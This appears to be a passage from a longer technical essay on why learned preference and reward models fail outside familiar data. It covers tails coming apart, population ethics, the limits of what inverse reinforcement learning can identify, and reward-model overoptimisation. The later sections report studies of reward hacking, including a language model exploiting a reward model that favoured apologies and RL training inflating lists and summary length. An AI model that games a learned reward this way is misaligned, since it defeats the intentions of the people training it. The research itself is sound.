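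People who need to extrapolate with Gaussian processes know that they have to add assumptions about the region without data. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a work of nuclear physics, fits a Gaussian process to 15 points from a simple curve and shows that its predictions return to zero outside the range of those points. It recommends using a different prior mean or a kernel with longer-range correlations, either of which adds such an assumption.

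*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prior from earlier data instead. To predict where a machine-learning model's performance will level off, it estimates the prior's mean and kernel from the complete learning curves of earlier models. This works because the earlier curves continue past the point where the new one breaks off. The equivalent data for preferences would be the judgements of people who already live with the outcome in question, and there are no such people when the outcome is unprecedented.

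### Happiness and the subway map

The features of real lives are correlated but not equal. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains why the most extreme cases of one feature are usually not the most extreme cases of another feature correlated with it. Tall men are better at basketball on average, but thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and don't play professionally. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not quite the best.

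He explains this by comparing how many people have each combination of traits. Suppose wealth depended equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two were independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, around 500 are three above it. Among those 500, about 11 should also be at least two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, so their scores on the two traits add up to five or more. The ten most intelligent people will mostly be close to average in conscientiousness, with totals near four. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger group.

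The gap also widens towards the extremes. If two features have a correlation of $r$, someone $z$ standard deviations above the mean on one is on average $rz$ standard deviations above the mean on the other. (Lewis writes $R^2$ here, but the correct coefficient is $r$.) With a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap is 0.5 standard deviations when $z = 1$ and 2 standard deviations when $z = 4$.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this to the meaning of words and then to ethics in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He began with surveys that measure happiness in different ways. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin America ranks highest when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Australia does very well on how few people are depressed, and African countries rank highest on how meaningful people find their lives.

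Later figures largely support the first two rankings. In life ratings for 2023–2025, Finland is first with 7.76 and Paraguay 57th with 6.20 (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, *International evidence on happiness and social media*, 2026). Yet Paraguay came top of Gallup's index of positive experiences for 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the world's most positive countries* (2019). Alexander's own example contrasted Finland with Costa Rica, but that contrast is now weaker because Costa Rica has since risen to fourth place for life ratings.

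He asks how a child learns the word "happy". Perhaps her father points out a millionaire with a loving family and calls him happy, and her mother calls a prisoner in chronic pain sad. These examples don't determine whether the word refers to satisfaction, to emotion or to some mixture. Two children could grow up with slightly different mixtures and still agree on 99.9 per cent of the cases they ever discuss, including that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They would discover the difference only when asked to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

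Alexander argues that the line of best fit through the data gives the correct mixture of satisfaction and emotion only if both features come in comparable units and matter equally, which is the point in dispute. He seems right, because the line describes how the two features are correlated in the population, not how to trade one against the other.

However, the happiness example is weaker evidence about preferences than it looks, because satisfaction and emotion already diverge in familiar lives. Jon Clifton reports in Gallup's *The Happiest People in the World?* that American women with a child rate their lives higher than women without one but also experience more stress. Anyone with friends in both situations has seen this kind of divergence. People can also know which of two lives they would rather have without knowing which to call happier, so some of the disagreement about Finland and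 Costa Rica is only about what "happier" means.

Alexander's argument about morality doesn't have this weakness. Moral theories, he says, are like the two children. People arrived at all of them from the same ordinary cases, so utilitarians, religious believers and those who think morality consists of rules all agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He thinks that, taken to the limit, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, the religious theory would have everybody singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-based theory would make everyone a libertarian.

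He then admits that his metaphor may have broken down. The person with the strongest grip still has a pretty strong arm, but by religious standards a universe of drugged rats is an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. He proposes the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map as a better picture. Several lines share the track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

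The two pictures differ because Lewis's athletes and millionaires all come from one population. The two features are correlated throughout that population because the same causes, such as training or good health, tend to produce both in everyone. An outcome that somebody builds on purpose need not follow that correlation. $P$ and $Q$ are examples, since each gets the highest score of the three by one rule and zero by another. A machine searching for the highest-scoring outcome would look for exactly such cases.

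One reader of Alexander's essay argued that it assumes satisfaction, emotion and meaning are real quantities, and that people differ only in how they weigh them. The reader recalled a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and assigns negative utility to blue ones. The real world isn't a flat grid, so it is unclear what the robot wants. In the same way, a score for "life satisfaction" might have no clear meaning for a being whose mind is very unlike a human one. An observer would then have to work out how the features apply to that being before extrapolating the rule for weighing them.

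### Total and average welfare

Alexander writes that his own views split on population ethics, and that utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. Population ethics is a good test of the argument because the two features are easy to define and exactly related.

Let $n$ be the number of people who ever live and $\bar w$ their average welfare, on a scale where anything above zero is a life worth living. Total welfare is $n\bar w$. When $n$ is fixed, the total is proportional to the average, so the two rank all outcomes alike. Most everyday moral choices, such as whether to build a hospital or keep a promise, hardly affect how many people will ever live. Someone who had faced only such choices couldn't tell from their own judgements whether they cared about the total or the average.

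The total and average rules rank 10 people at level 8 and 100 people at level 1 differently. The total rule ranks the larger population higher because its total is 100 rather than 80, while the average rule ranks the smaller one higher because its average is 8 rather than 1.

As with Mara's weighted averages, these two rules belong to a large family. Score each outcome by

$$n^{\alpha}\,\bar w .$$

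Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the total and $\alpha = 0$ the average. When $n$ is fixed, every other value gives the same ranking as these two. In the example, the smaller population ranks higher for any $\alpha$ below about 0.90, and the larger one ranks higher above that. Another rule keeps the total but subtracts a fixed amount $c$ for each person, so that adding a life counts as an improvement only if its level is above $c$. This also changes no comparison when the population is fixed, but a $c$ of only 0.25 gives the smaller population 77.5 and the larger one 75, reversing the total rule's ranking.

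People do make decisions about creating people. For example, a couple in a community of 100 people at level 5 might be able to have a child at level 4. The birth would raise the total from 500 to 504 and lower the average from 5 to about 4.99. Few people would blame the parents for lowering the average by having a happy child, which is some evidence against the average rule. But this case is very near the strip. The total rule, the version that subtracts 0.25 per person, and the family of rules above for any $\alpha$ greater than about 0.2 all approve of the birth, even though they disagree about the 10 people and the 100.

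### Horror at both extremes

The extremes of both theories repel Alexander. A reader took this as a sign that he has a definite moral system, arguing that something must be producing the disgust and that without such a system Alexander would be indifferent to both.

Another reader, gjm, replied that people can react strongly to an outcome without having made a considered judgement about it. For example, people feel more strongly about killing cute animals than ugly ones, but many decide on reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. The first reader insisted that moral judgements must come from somewhere, and gjm agreed that everyone has a "Real Moral Something". But he didn't think it should be called a system if the only way to predict a person's answers were to ask them each question, and if those answers varied with their mood.

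Both readers have a point. The horror is evidence, and ordinary choices couldn't have supplied it, because it concerns outcomes off the strip. If Mara recoils from both $P$ and $Q$, that counts against judging lives by satisfaction alone or by emotion alone. It also counts against the mean, which rates both as equal to the best life she knows, so the minimum is the only one of the four rules left.

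But the minimum isn't the only rule with this property. The geometric mean, $\sqrt{se}$, also reproduces Mara's five scores and gives $P$, $Q$ and $R$ the scores 0, 0 and 6. The two rules differ on a life at (10,4). The minimum scores it 4, below $R$, and the geometric mean scores it about 6.3, above $R$. Mara's horror at the extremes doesn't help decide between that life and $R$, and she may have no strong reaction to the comparison.

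In population ethics, it is harder to find a rule that avoids horrifying results at both extremes. The average rule ranks a single person at level 9 above ten billion at level 8. The total rule always ranks some sufficiently large population of barely worthwhile lives above any given number of excellent ones, a result that Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Choosing an $\alpha$ between the two still leads to the repugnant conclusion, but it takes a larger population than under the total rule. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 10 people at level 8 rank above the 100 at level 1, but below any population at level 1 that is larger than 640.

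## Learned reward functions when the environment changes

Two models can diverge on a new case even when every outcome in it is familiar, if an action now produces those outcomes with different probabilities. Suppose a doctor often prescribes a drug that cures half of her patients and injures the other half. An observer could think that she cares about her patients and that, to her, the benefit of a cure slightly outweighs the harm of an injury, or that she likes prescribing the drug and doesn't care what happens next. Both explanations fit her record, but they imply opposite advice about a contaminated batch that injures everyone who takes it.

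### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible over a series of steps. At each step the system is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, which leads to a next state $s'$. The *transition probabilities* $\tau$ give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A *reward function* assigns each step a number $R(s,a,s')$, and a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every state.

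*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that would explain the policy somebody follows in an environment. The method is attractive because a reward function can, in principle, guide action in other environments where copying the person's behaviour would make no sense.

To infer rewards from behaviour, the observer needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common ones. The simplest is that people always take the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that they take each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Better actions are then more likely, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer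 mistakes. The third is that people maximise reward plus a bonus for random behaviour. Real people fit none of these exactly, but the ambiguities below would arise even if they did.

### Two changes that leave behaviour the same

Suppose that leaving a patient untreated has a reward of 0 and that each case ends after one decision. The *habit function* gives the doctor 1 for prescribing, whether the patient is cured or injured. The *health function* gives her 100 for a cure and −98 for an injury. The expected reward of prescribing is the same under both:

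$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}(100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-98) \;=\; 1.$$

If the doctor is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 0.02$, she prescribes the drug in 50.5 per cent of cases under either function. Watching her for longer doesn't help tell the two functions apart. She chooses before anyone knows how the patient will respond, so only the expected reward can influence her. With the contaminated batch, prescribing is worth 1 under the habit function and −98 under the health function.

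*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) calls this kind of change *$S'$-redistribution*. It moves reward between an action's next states while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. A next state with probability zero contributes nothing to the expectation, so its reward can be any number.

A preference for simple functions probably wouldn't solve the problem here, because it would select the habit function, which is almost certainly wrong about the doctor.

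The other change is *potential shaping*. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward of every step by

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the additions are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can change the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

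The rewards that shaping adds cancel out under the discount factor used to calculate them, but may not under another. With $\gamma = 0.9$, setting $\Phi$ to 100 in one state adds 90 for entering that state and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. For someone who discounts at 0.9, the net value is $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. But if a system with a discount factor of 0.8 adopts the same reward function, the net value is $90 - 0.8 \times 100 = 10$, and the system may go out of its way to visit that state. With a potential of 1,000, the net value would be 100. Skalse and Abate use an example of this kind to show that behaviour under one discount factor can't guarantee the right choices under another, however close the two are.

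Redistribution is harmless if only the discount factor changes, since each action keeps its expected reward. Shaping is harmless if only the transition probabilities change, since the shaping terms cancel over any sequence of states.

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind leaves open even when the supply is unlimited:

| Data | What remains open |
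|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or randomness-seeking behaviour | Shaping and redistribution |
| Perfectly optimal behaviour that includes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between whole histories | Shaping with an equal potential for all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of histories | Rewards for impossible steps |

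Perfect behaviour is less informative than behaviour with mistakes, because how often someone makes a mistake depends on how bad it is. If the doctor never errs, her choices show that prescribing is better than doing nothing, but not how much better.

None of this matters as long as the environment stays the same. If the doctor is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so a system that maximises any of them will do what she would want. If she is perfectly optimal instead, the reward functions that fit her behaviour still have the same best policies, but they may rank the other policies differently.

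### The transfer lemma

The contaminated batch is an instance of a general result. Let $\tau_1$ be the transition probabilities during training and $\tau_2$ those after deployment. Take any true reward function $R$, and for each state and action choose any target value $v(s,a)$. Skalse and Abate prove that there is another reward function $R'$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[R'(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[R(s,a,S')] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

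$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[R'(s,a,S')] = v(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \ne \tau_2(s,a).$$

The first line means $R'$ and $R$ produce the same behaviour in training. The second means that, after deployment, every action whose transitions have changed can have any expected reward.

The proof takes one state and action at a time. The unknowns $R'(s,a,s')$, one for each next state, must satisfy two linear equations. The equations can conflict only if the probabilities in one are a multiple of the probabilities in the other. Both sets add up to 1, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the sets would be identical. If the sets differ, the equations have a solution. Each state-action pair has its own unknowns, so one can solve for each pair separately and combine the results.

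For the doctor, let $x$ be the reward for a cure and $y$ the reward for an injury. Her behaviour requires $(x+y)/2 = 1$, and the contaminated batch is worth $y$. Setting $y = v$ and $x = 2 - v$ makes the batch worth any chosen $v$, and $v = -98$ gives the health function.

Surprisingly, the change in the environment can be tiny. If the cure rate falls from 50 to 49 per cent, prescribing is still worth 1 under the habit function, but under the health function it is worth

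$$0.49 \times 100 - 0.51 \times 98 = -0.98,$$

so the health function now recommends leaving patients untreated. To bring the value down to −98, the rewards would have to be 4,951 for a cure and −4,949 for an injury.

Those numbers suggest a partial defence, which is to limit the size of rewards. The lemma has no such limit. If the observer knows that all rewards are between −100 and 100, moving one percentage point of probability can change an action's expected reward by at most 2. This helps when a robot moves from a simulator to a real floor with slightly more friction, although small differences can still add up over many steps. It does not help with the contaminated batch, because the health function stays within the limit.

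Skalse and Abate also measure how wrong a learned reward function can be. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies the same way and 1 when their rankings are opposite. For any behaviour observed in training, there are two reward functions that both fit it but whose distance after deployment is arbitrarily close to 1. This happens even if the transition probabilities differ between training and deployment in only one state.

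Two reward functions can lead to the same behavior in one environment and opposite behavior in another. Suppose a robot moves on a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal chances, and the other directions work the same way. The first reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. The second gives −1 for a move straight right, 2 for a diagonal move to the right, 1 for a move straight left, and −2 for a diagonal move to the left. Under both functions, trying to go right has an expected reward of 1, since $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$, and trying to go up or down has an expected reward of 0. On dry ground, where the robot always goes where it intends, it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

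This worst-case result shows that a badly wrong reward function fits the data, but not that a learning program will learn it. Which of the fitting functions the program learns depends on its built-in biases, just as the ranking of Mara's three strange lives depended on which model the observer chose.

The lemma covers all three assumptions about behaviour, and any other data computable from the $Q$ values. It doesn't cover comparisons between things that have actually happened. Suppose a person compares "the doctor prescribed the drug and the patient recovered" with "nothing happened", and their choices are as noisy as the doctor's. Under the health function, the person picks the recovery about 88 per cent of the time, and picks an injury over nothing only 12 per cent of the time. Under the habit function, both figures are 50.5 per cent. A few dozen comparisons would be enough to distinguish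 the two functions.

This success depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If people compared single cases without errors, their answers would show only how they rank the outcomes, which isn't enough to judge a gamble such as prescribing the drug. Even ideal noisy comparisons don't determine the reward for steps that were impossible in the original environment. For example, if the new batch has a side effect that the old drug could never cause, nobody has compared that side effect with anything.

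### Rewards that depend only on the state

The lemma requires a reward function that can depend on the next state. Many researchers use simpler functions $R(s,a)$, which give an action the same reward wherever it leads. Redistribution on its own is impossible with these functions, and the lemma no longer applies. Skalse and Abate caution that using the simpler form helps only if the true reward function has that form.

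Even then, some ambiguity survives. Shaping normally introduces a term that depends on the next state, but redistribution can replace that term by its average. Together they allow the change

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$$

for any $\Phi$. The average uses the training probabilities, so the change may no longer be harmless when those probabilities do.

For example, suppose the doctor's patients now spend one step in a cured or injured state before the case closes, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. One reward function gives 1 for prescribing and nothing afterwards. Another gives 1 for prescribing, then 110 in the cured state or −110 in the injured state. With the ordinary drug, the later rewards average to zero, so prescribing is worth 1 under both functions. With the contaminated batch, it is worth 1 under the first function and $1 - 0.9 \times 110 = -98$ under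 the second, as before.

Making the reward depend only on state and action removes most of the freedom. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function that also depends on the next state consists of 400 numbers. Boltzmann-rational behaviour fixes only 30 dimensions and leaves 370 open. A reward function of state and action alone consists of 40 numbers, and the same behaviour leaves 10 dimensions open, one for each state's potential.

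If the reward depends only on the state, the formula above implies that a potential $\Phi$ produces another reward function of this form exactly when, in each state, all actions lead to the same average $\Phi$. If only constant potentials have this property, behaviour in one environment determines the reward function up to an added constant, and that constant doesn't affect any choice when every run has the same length. The doctor's behaviour doesn't determine the reward function this closely, because a non-constant potential also has the property. If $\Phi$ is −110 in the cured state, 110 in the injured state and 0 in every other state, its average is zero whether or not she prescribes the drug.

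### Watching the same person in several environments

Observing the doctor in one environment reveals only one average, so an obvious remedy is to observe her in another. Suppose she also works at a second clinic, where the drug cures 90 per cent of her patients. Prescribing there is still worth 1 under the habit function but $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 98 = 80.2$ under the health function. With $\beta = 0.02$, she would prescribe in 50.5 per cent of cases if the habit function were true and in 83 per cent if the health function were. Her behaviour at the two clinics gives two equations for the two unknown rewards, which is enough to find both.

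A third possible result would add a third unknown, so the observer would need a third clinic. In one-step cases like these, the data determine an action's value in a new environment when the action's probabilities there are a weighted sum of those already observed, with negative weights allowed. A result that occurs at none of the clinics is never part of such a sum, so its reward remains unknown however many clinics the observer visits.

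Rewards that depend only on state and action need fewer environments, even in long sequences of decisions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two can be enough to determine such a function up to an added constant, if the people observed share the same reward function and their environments differ enough. The change formula above shows what "enough" means for Boltzmann-rational people who share a discount factor. A change is undetectable in both environments only if there are potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ with

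$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[\Phi_1(S')] - \Phi_1(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[\Phi_2(S')] - \Phi_2(s)$$

for every state and action. The environments differ enough when constant potentials are the only solution. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns, so two environments picked at random will usually do.

The same work proves that the reward function is not identifiable when there are exogenous variables, which the person's actions don't influence. Suppose a farmer enjoys sunny days. If nothing she does affects the weather in any of the environments, her enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of every policy and has no effect on her behaviour. An observer could watch her on many farms without learning whether she likes or hates sunshine. Her preference would matter once a system could control the weather, but it could not be inferred from her past behaviour.

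The observer may also be able to choose the environments. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a learner that can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions. This learner can recover the reward function as far as theory allows with a logarithmic number of experiments. In practice, an experimenter has a limited set of environments, such as a robot arm with a few different loads, and every demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

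Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this practical case and bound the loss from acting on the result. If $r^*$ is the true reward function and a system optimises a learned function $r$ in environment $P$, its regret is

$$V_P(\text{best policy for } r^*) - V_P(\text{best policy for } r),$$

where $V_P$ is the value under the true function, including a bonus for randomness. Leaving that bonus aside, a system that learned the habit function when the health function was true would have a regret of 98 with the contaminated batch, because it would prescribe the drug when it should do nothing. The opposite mistake would cost only 1.

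Their method first cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then repeatedly collects demonstrations in the environment where they would add the most information. The mathematics resembles the variance formula for Mara's judgements of lives. Regret in an environment is high when good behaviour there depends on features of the reward function that earlier demonstrations barely tested. After $n$ rounds, the worst regret across the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward function.

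These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the demonstrator's level of randomness is known. Villin and colleagues show that if the demonstrator departs from the assumed model, the bound on regret grows in proportion to how suboptimal the demonstrations are. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in the opposite order. Their result looks more pessimistic, but the two are compatible because regret depends on the size of the stakes and Skalse and Abate's distance does not. Their proof uses a person who is nearly indifferent between all policies. An observer can easily get such a person's preferences backwards, but acting on the mistake causes very little regret.

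For environments outside the available set, the regret falls at the same rate, but a bias remains that more demonstrations can't remove. Some parts of the reward function may not affect behaviour in any environment the experimenter can set up, but can affect it in a new one.

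## Optimisation and the measured disagreement between trained models

In the examples so far, the novel case came from outside, when a company brought out a strong drink or the doctor received a contaminated batch. A system that maximises a fitted model selects its own cases, and its search for high scores often leads it far from the data.

### Two curves and a widening search

Let $x$ be the amount of something an agent produces, and let the familiar range run from 0 to 10. Compare two utility functions:

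$$u(x) = x, \qquad v(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{40}.$$

Both rise all the way from 0 to 10, so they rank every pair of familiar outcomes identically. Now suppose that $v$ is right and the agent maximises $u$. It will produce as much as it can, and the true value of the result depends on how much that is:

| Largest $x$ within reach | Score under $u$ | True value under $v$ | Average true value of a random choice |
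|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 60 | −30 | 0 |

Maximising the wrong model does no harm while the agent's range extends no further than 20. At 20 the agent reaches the best possible outcome, because $v$ peaks there. Every increase in range beyond that makes the result worse. Past 30, the agent would do better on average by choosing at random, and at 60 it picks the worst outcome available.

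An ordinary accuracy test barely reveals this. The two functions disagree about a pair of outcomes only when the two amounts add up to more than 40. If the range ends at 30, this is true of 22 per cent of randomly drawn pairs, so $u$ ranks 78 per cent of them correctly, yet maximising $u$ does no better than choosing at random. The test misses the problem because it counts all pairs equally, while the agent acts only on the outcome at the top of the scale.

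Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into several kinds in 2018. The two curves are an example of one of these, *extremal Goodhart*, in which the relation between measure and goal holds in ordinary cases but fails at extreme values. The fastest servers in tennis are a milder case, since they are still very good players.

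The damage depends on $v$ turning downwards. If the right function were $\sqrt{x}$, maximising $u$ would maximise it too. But most outcomes have more than one feature, and an agent with limited resources can often increase the feature it scores only by reducing the others. Even if more of each feature is always better, the agent could end up producing the life $P$, with a satisfaction of 10 and no enjoyment.

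### Overoptimised reward models

AI developers meet this problem in practice with reward models. A *reward model* is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of AI answers and gives each answer a score $r$. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_2) - r(y_1))}}.$$

Developers then optimise for high scores. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one that scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, the reward model ends up scoring answers that differ from those it was trained on. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*.

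Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64. Reinforcement learning often produces a much larger divergence.

In an influential 2022 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people so that they would have a known right answer. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and optimised against the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell beyond some point while the proxy score kept rising. This is called *overoptimisation*.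 For best-of-n sampling, Gao and his co-authors fitted the curve $\alpha d - \beta d^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence. The function $v$ is this curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/40$.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model exploited this during training.

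Later work looked at what delays the fall in gold score. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxy models lead to higher gold scores, while the size of the language model made little difference between the two sizes Gao and his co-authors tried. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

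The proxy's own scores don't reveal the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers. The standard model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's picks the lowest of the three sets.

More preference data raises the amount of optimisation a proxy can support, but very slowly. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling from a simple model in which the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and carries no information about the rest. The best anyone can do is pick the best of those $2M$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of a logarithm.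 If a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given question, and the KL divergence may not exceed $K$, the gain over the original language model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the maximum gain and may do harm. The researchers tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. This fit is better than one might expect, because the derivation assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any other, whereas real reward models generalise.

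These experiments can measure how a proxy departs from a known target, but that target is a gold model, which is itself a network. They can't show whether people would agree with the gold model's scores for the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces.

### Twenty-five reward models from the same choices

To measure underdetermination directly, researchers need several models that fit the same data equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) produced such models by changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. They pretrained five copies of a language model on general text, each with its own seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task at each model size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks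 were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the familiar kind, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task and size. A developer who looked only at this test would have little reason to prefer one model over another.

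Best-of-n sampling separated them. The table gives the share of cases in which two of the largest models picked the same Reddit summary:

| Summaries to choose from | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining seeds | 78% | 62% | 40% | 26% |
| Same pretraining seed | 86% | 74% | 57% | 43% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 6% | 2% |

When choosing among 16 answers, models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time. This was true at every model size tested, for both Reddit summaries and helpful replies.

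Part of this decline is harmless, because a longer list contains more near-ties and it matters little which of two equally good summaries a model picks. The other models' scores for the winner are a better test. The largest models rated their own best-of-64 summaries 2.2 points above an average summary. Models with a different pretraining seed rated the same summaries 1.7 points above average, or 76 per cent as much. For the best of two, the share was also 76 per cent. One would expect a constant share if the two models' scores were correlated, as athletes' traits are, with a correlation here of about 0.76. So the models overrated their picks by more as the list grew from two summaries to 64, but the figures show no sign of a downturn like the one in $v$.

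Reinforcement learning had a larger effect. As training on the Reddit task went on, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the language model's summaries, because training had fitted the language model to the peculiarities of one reward model. Agreement fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak, and it was substantially lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

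### Averaging the models, and the errors they share

An obvious remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. If one model wrongly gives an answer a high score, the others pull it down. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The average error of five models then has variance

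$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{5}\right).$$

Averaging five models leaves a fifth of the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three fifths remains, and averaging more models cannot bring it below a half.

Comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so each model's scores for that question can all include an arbitrary constant, which may differ between models. This constant doesn't change how a single model ranks the answers, but it would make the median or minimum of five models' scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty in training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

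They then compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that shared one, using a still larger reward model as the judge. In best-of-64 sampling on the Reddit task, summaries that a single large model picked beat those of the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with a shared pretraining seed and 90 per cent for one with different seeds.

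The difference was greater in reinforcement learning. The following scores are from the same judge, for helpful replies trained with the smallest reward models. A smaller penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point:

| Penalty | One reward model | Five, same pretraining seed | Five, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
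| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The scores for one reward model rise and then collapse, as $v$ does. An ensemble with different pretraining seeds delays the fall and makes it much smaller. A larger reward model does the same. A single model with 3 billion parameters reached 2.32 at a penalty of 0.025 and fell only to 2.25 at 0.01.

These figures may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same preference data and could share the smaller models' errors. The researchers found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning when they used a general language model as the judge instead.

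Averaging can't remove an error that all the models make, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. In the preference data for helpful replies, about 8 per cent of answers contained lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. The preference data slightly favoured both traits, and training greatly exaggerated them. In the news task, summaries became shorter and left out figures, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

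Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the ensembles showed no disagreement about such answers. Disagreement among the members is a good guide to uncertainty about borderline cases, but it understates uncertainty about answers far from the training data, because the members can all extrapolate in the same mistaken way. Similarly, several weighted sums fitted to Mara's judgements could agree about the life $P$ and all be wrong.

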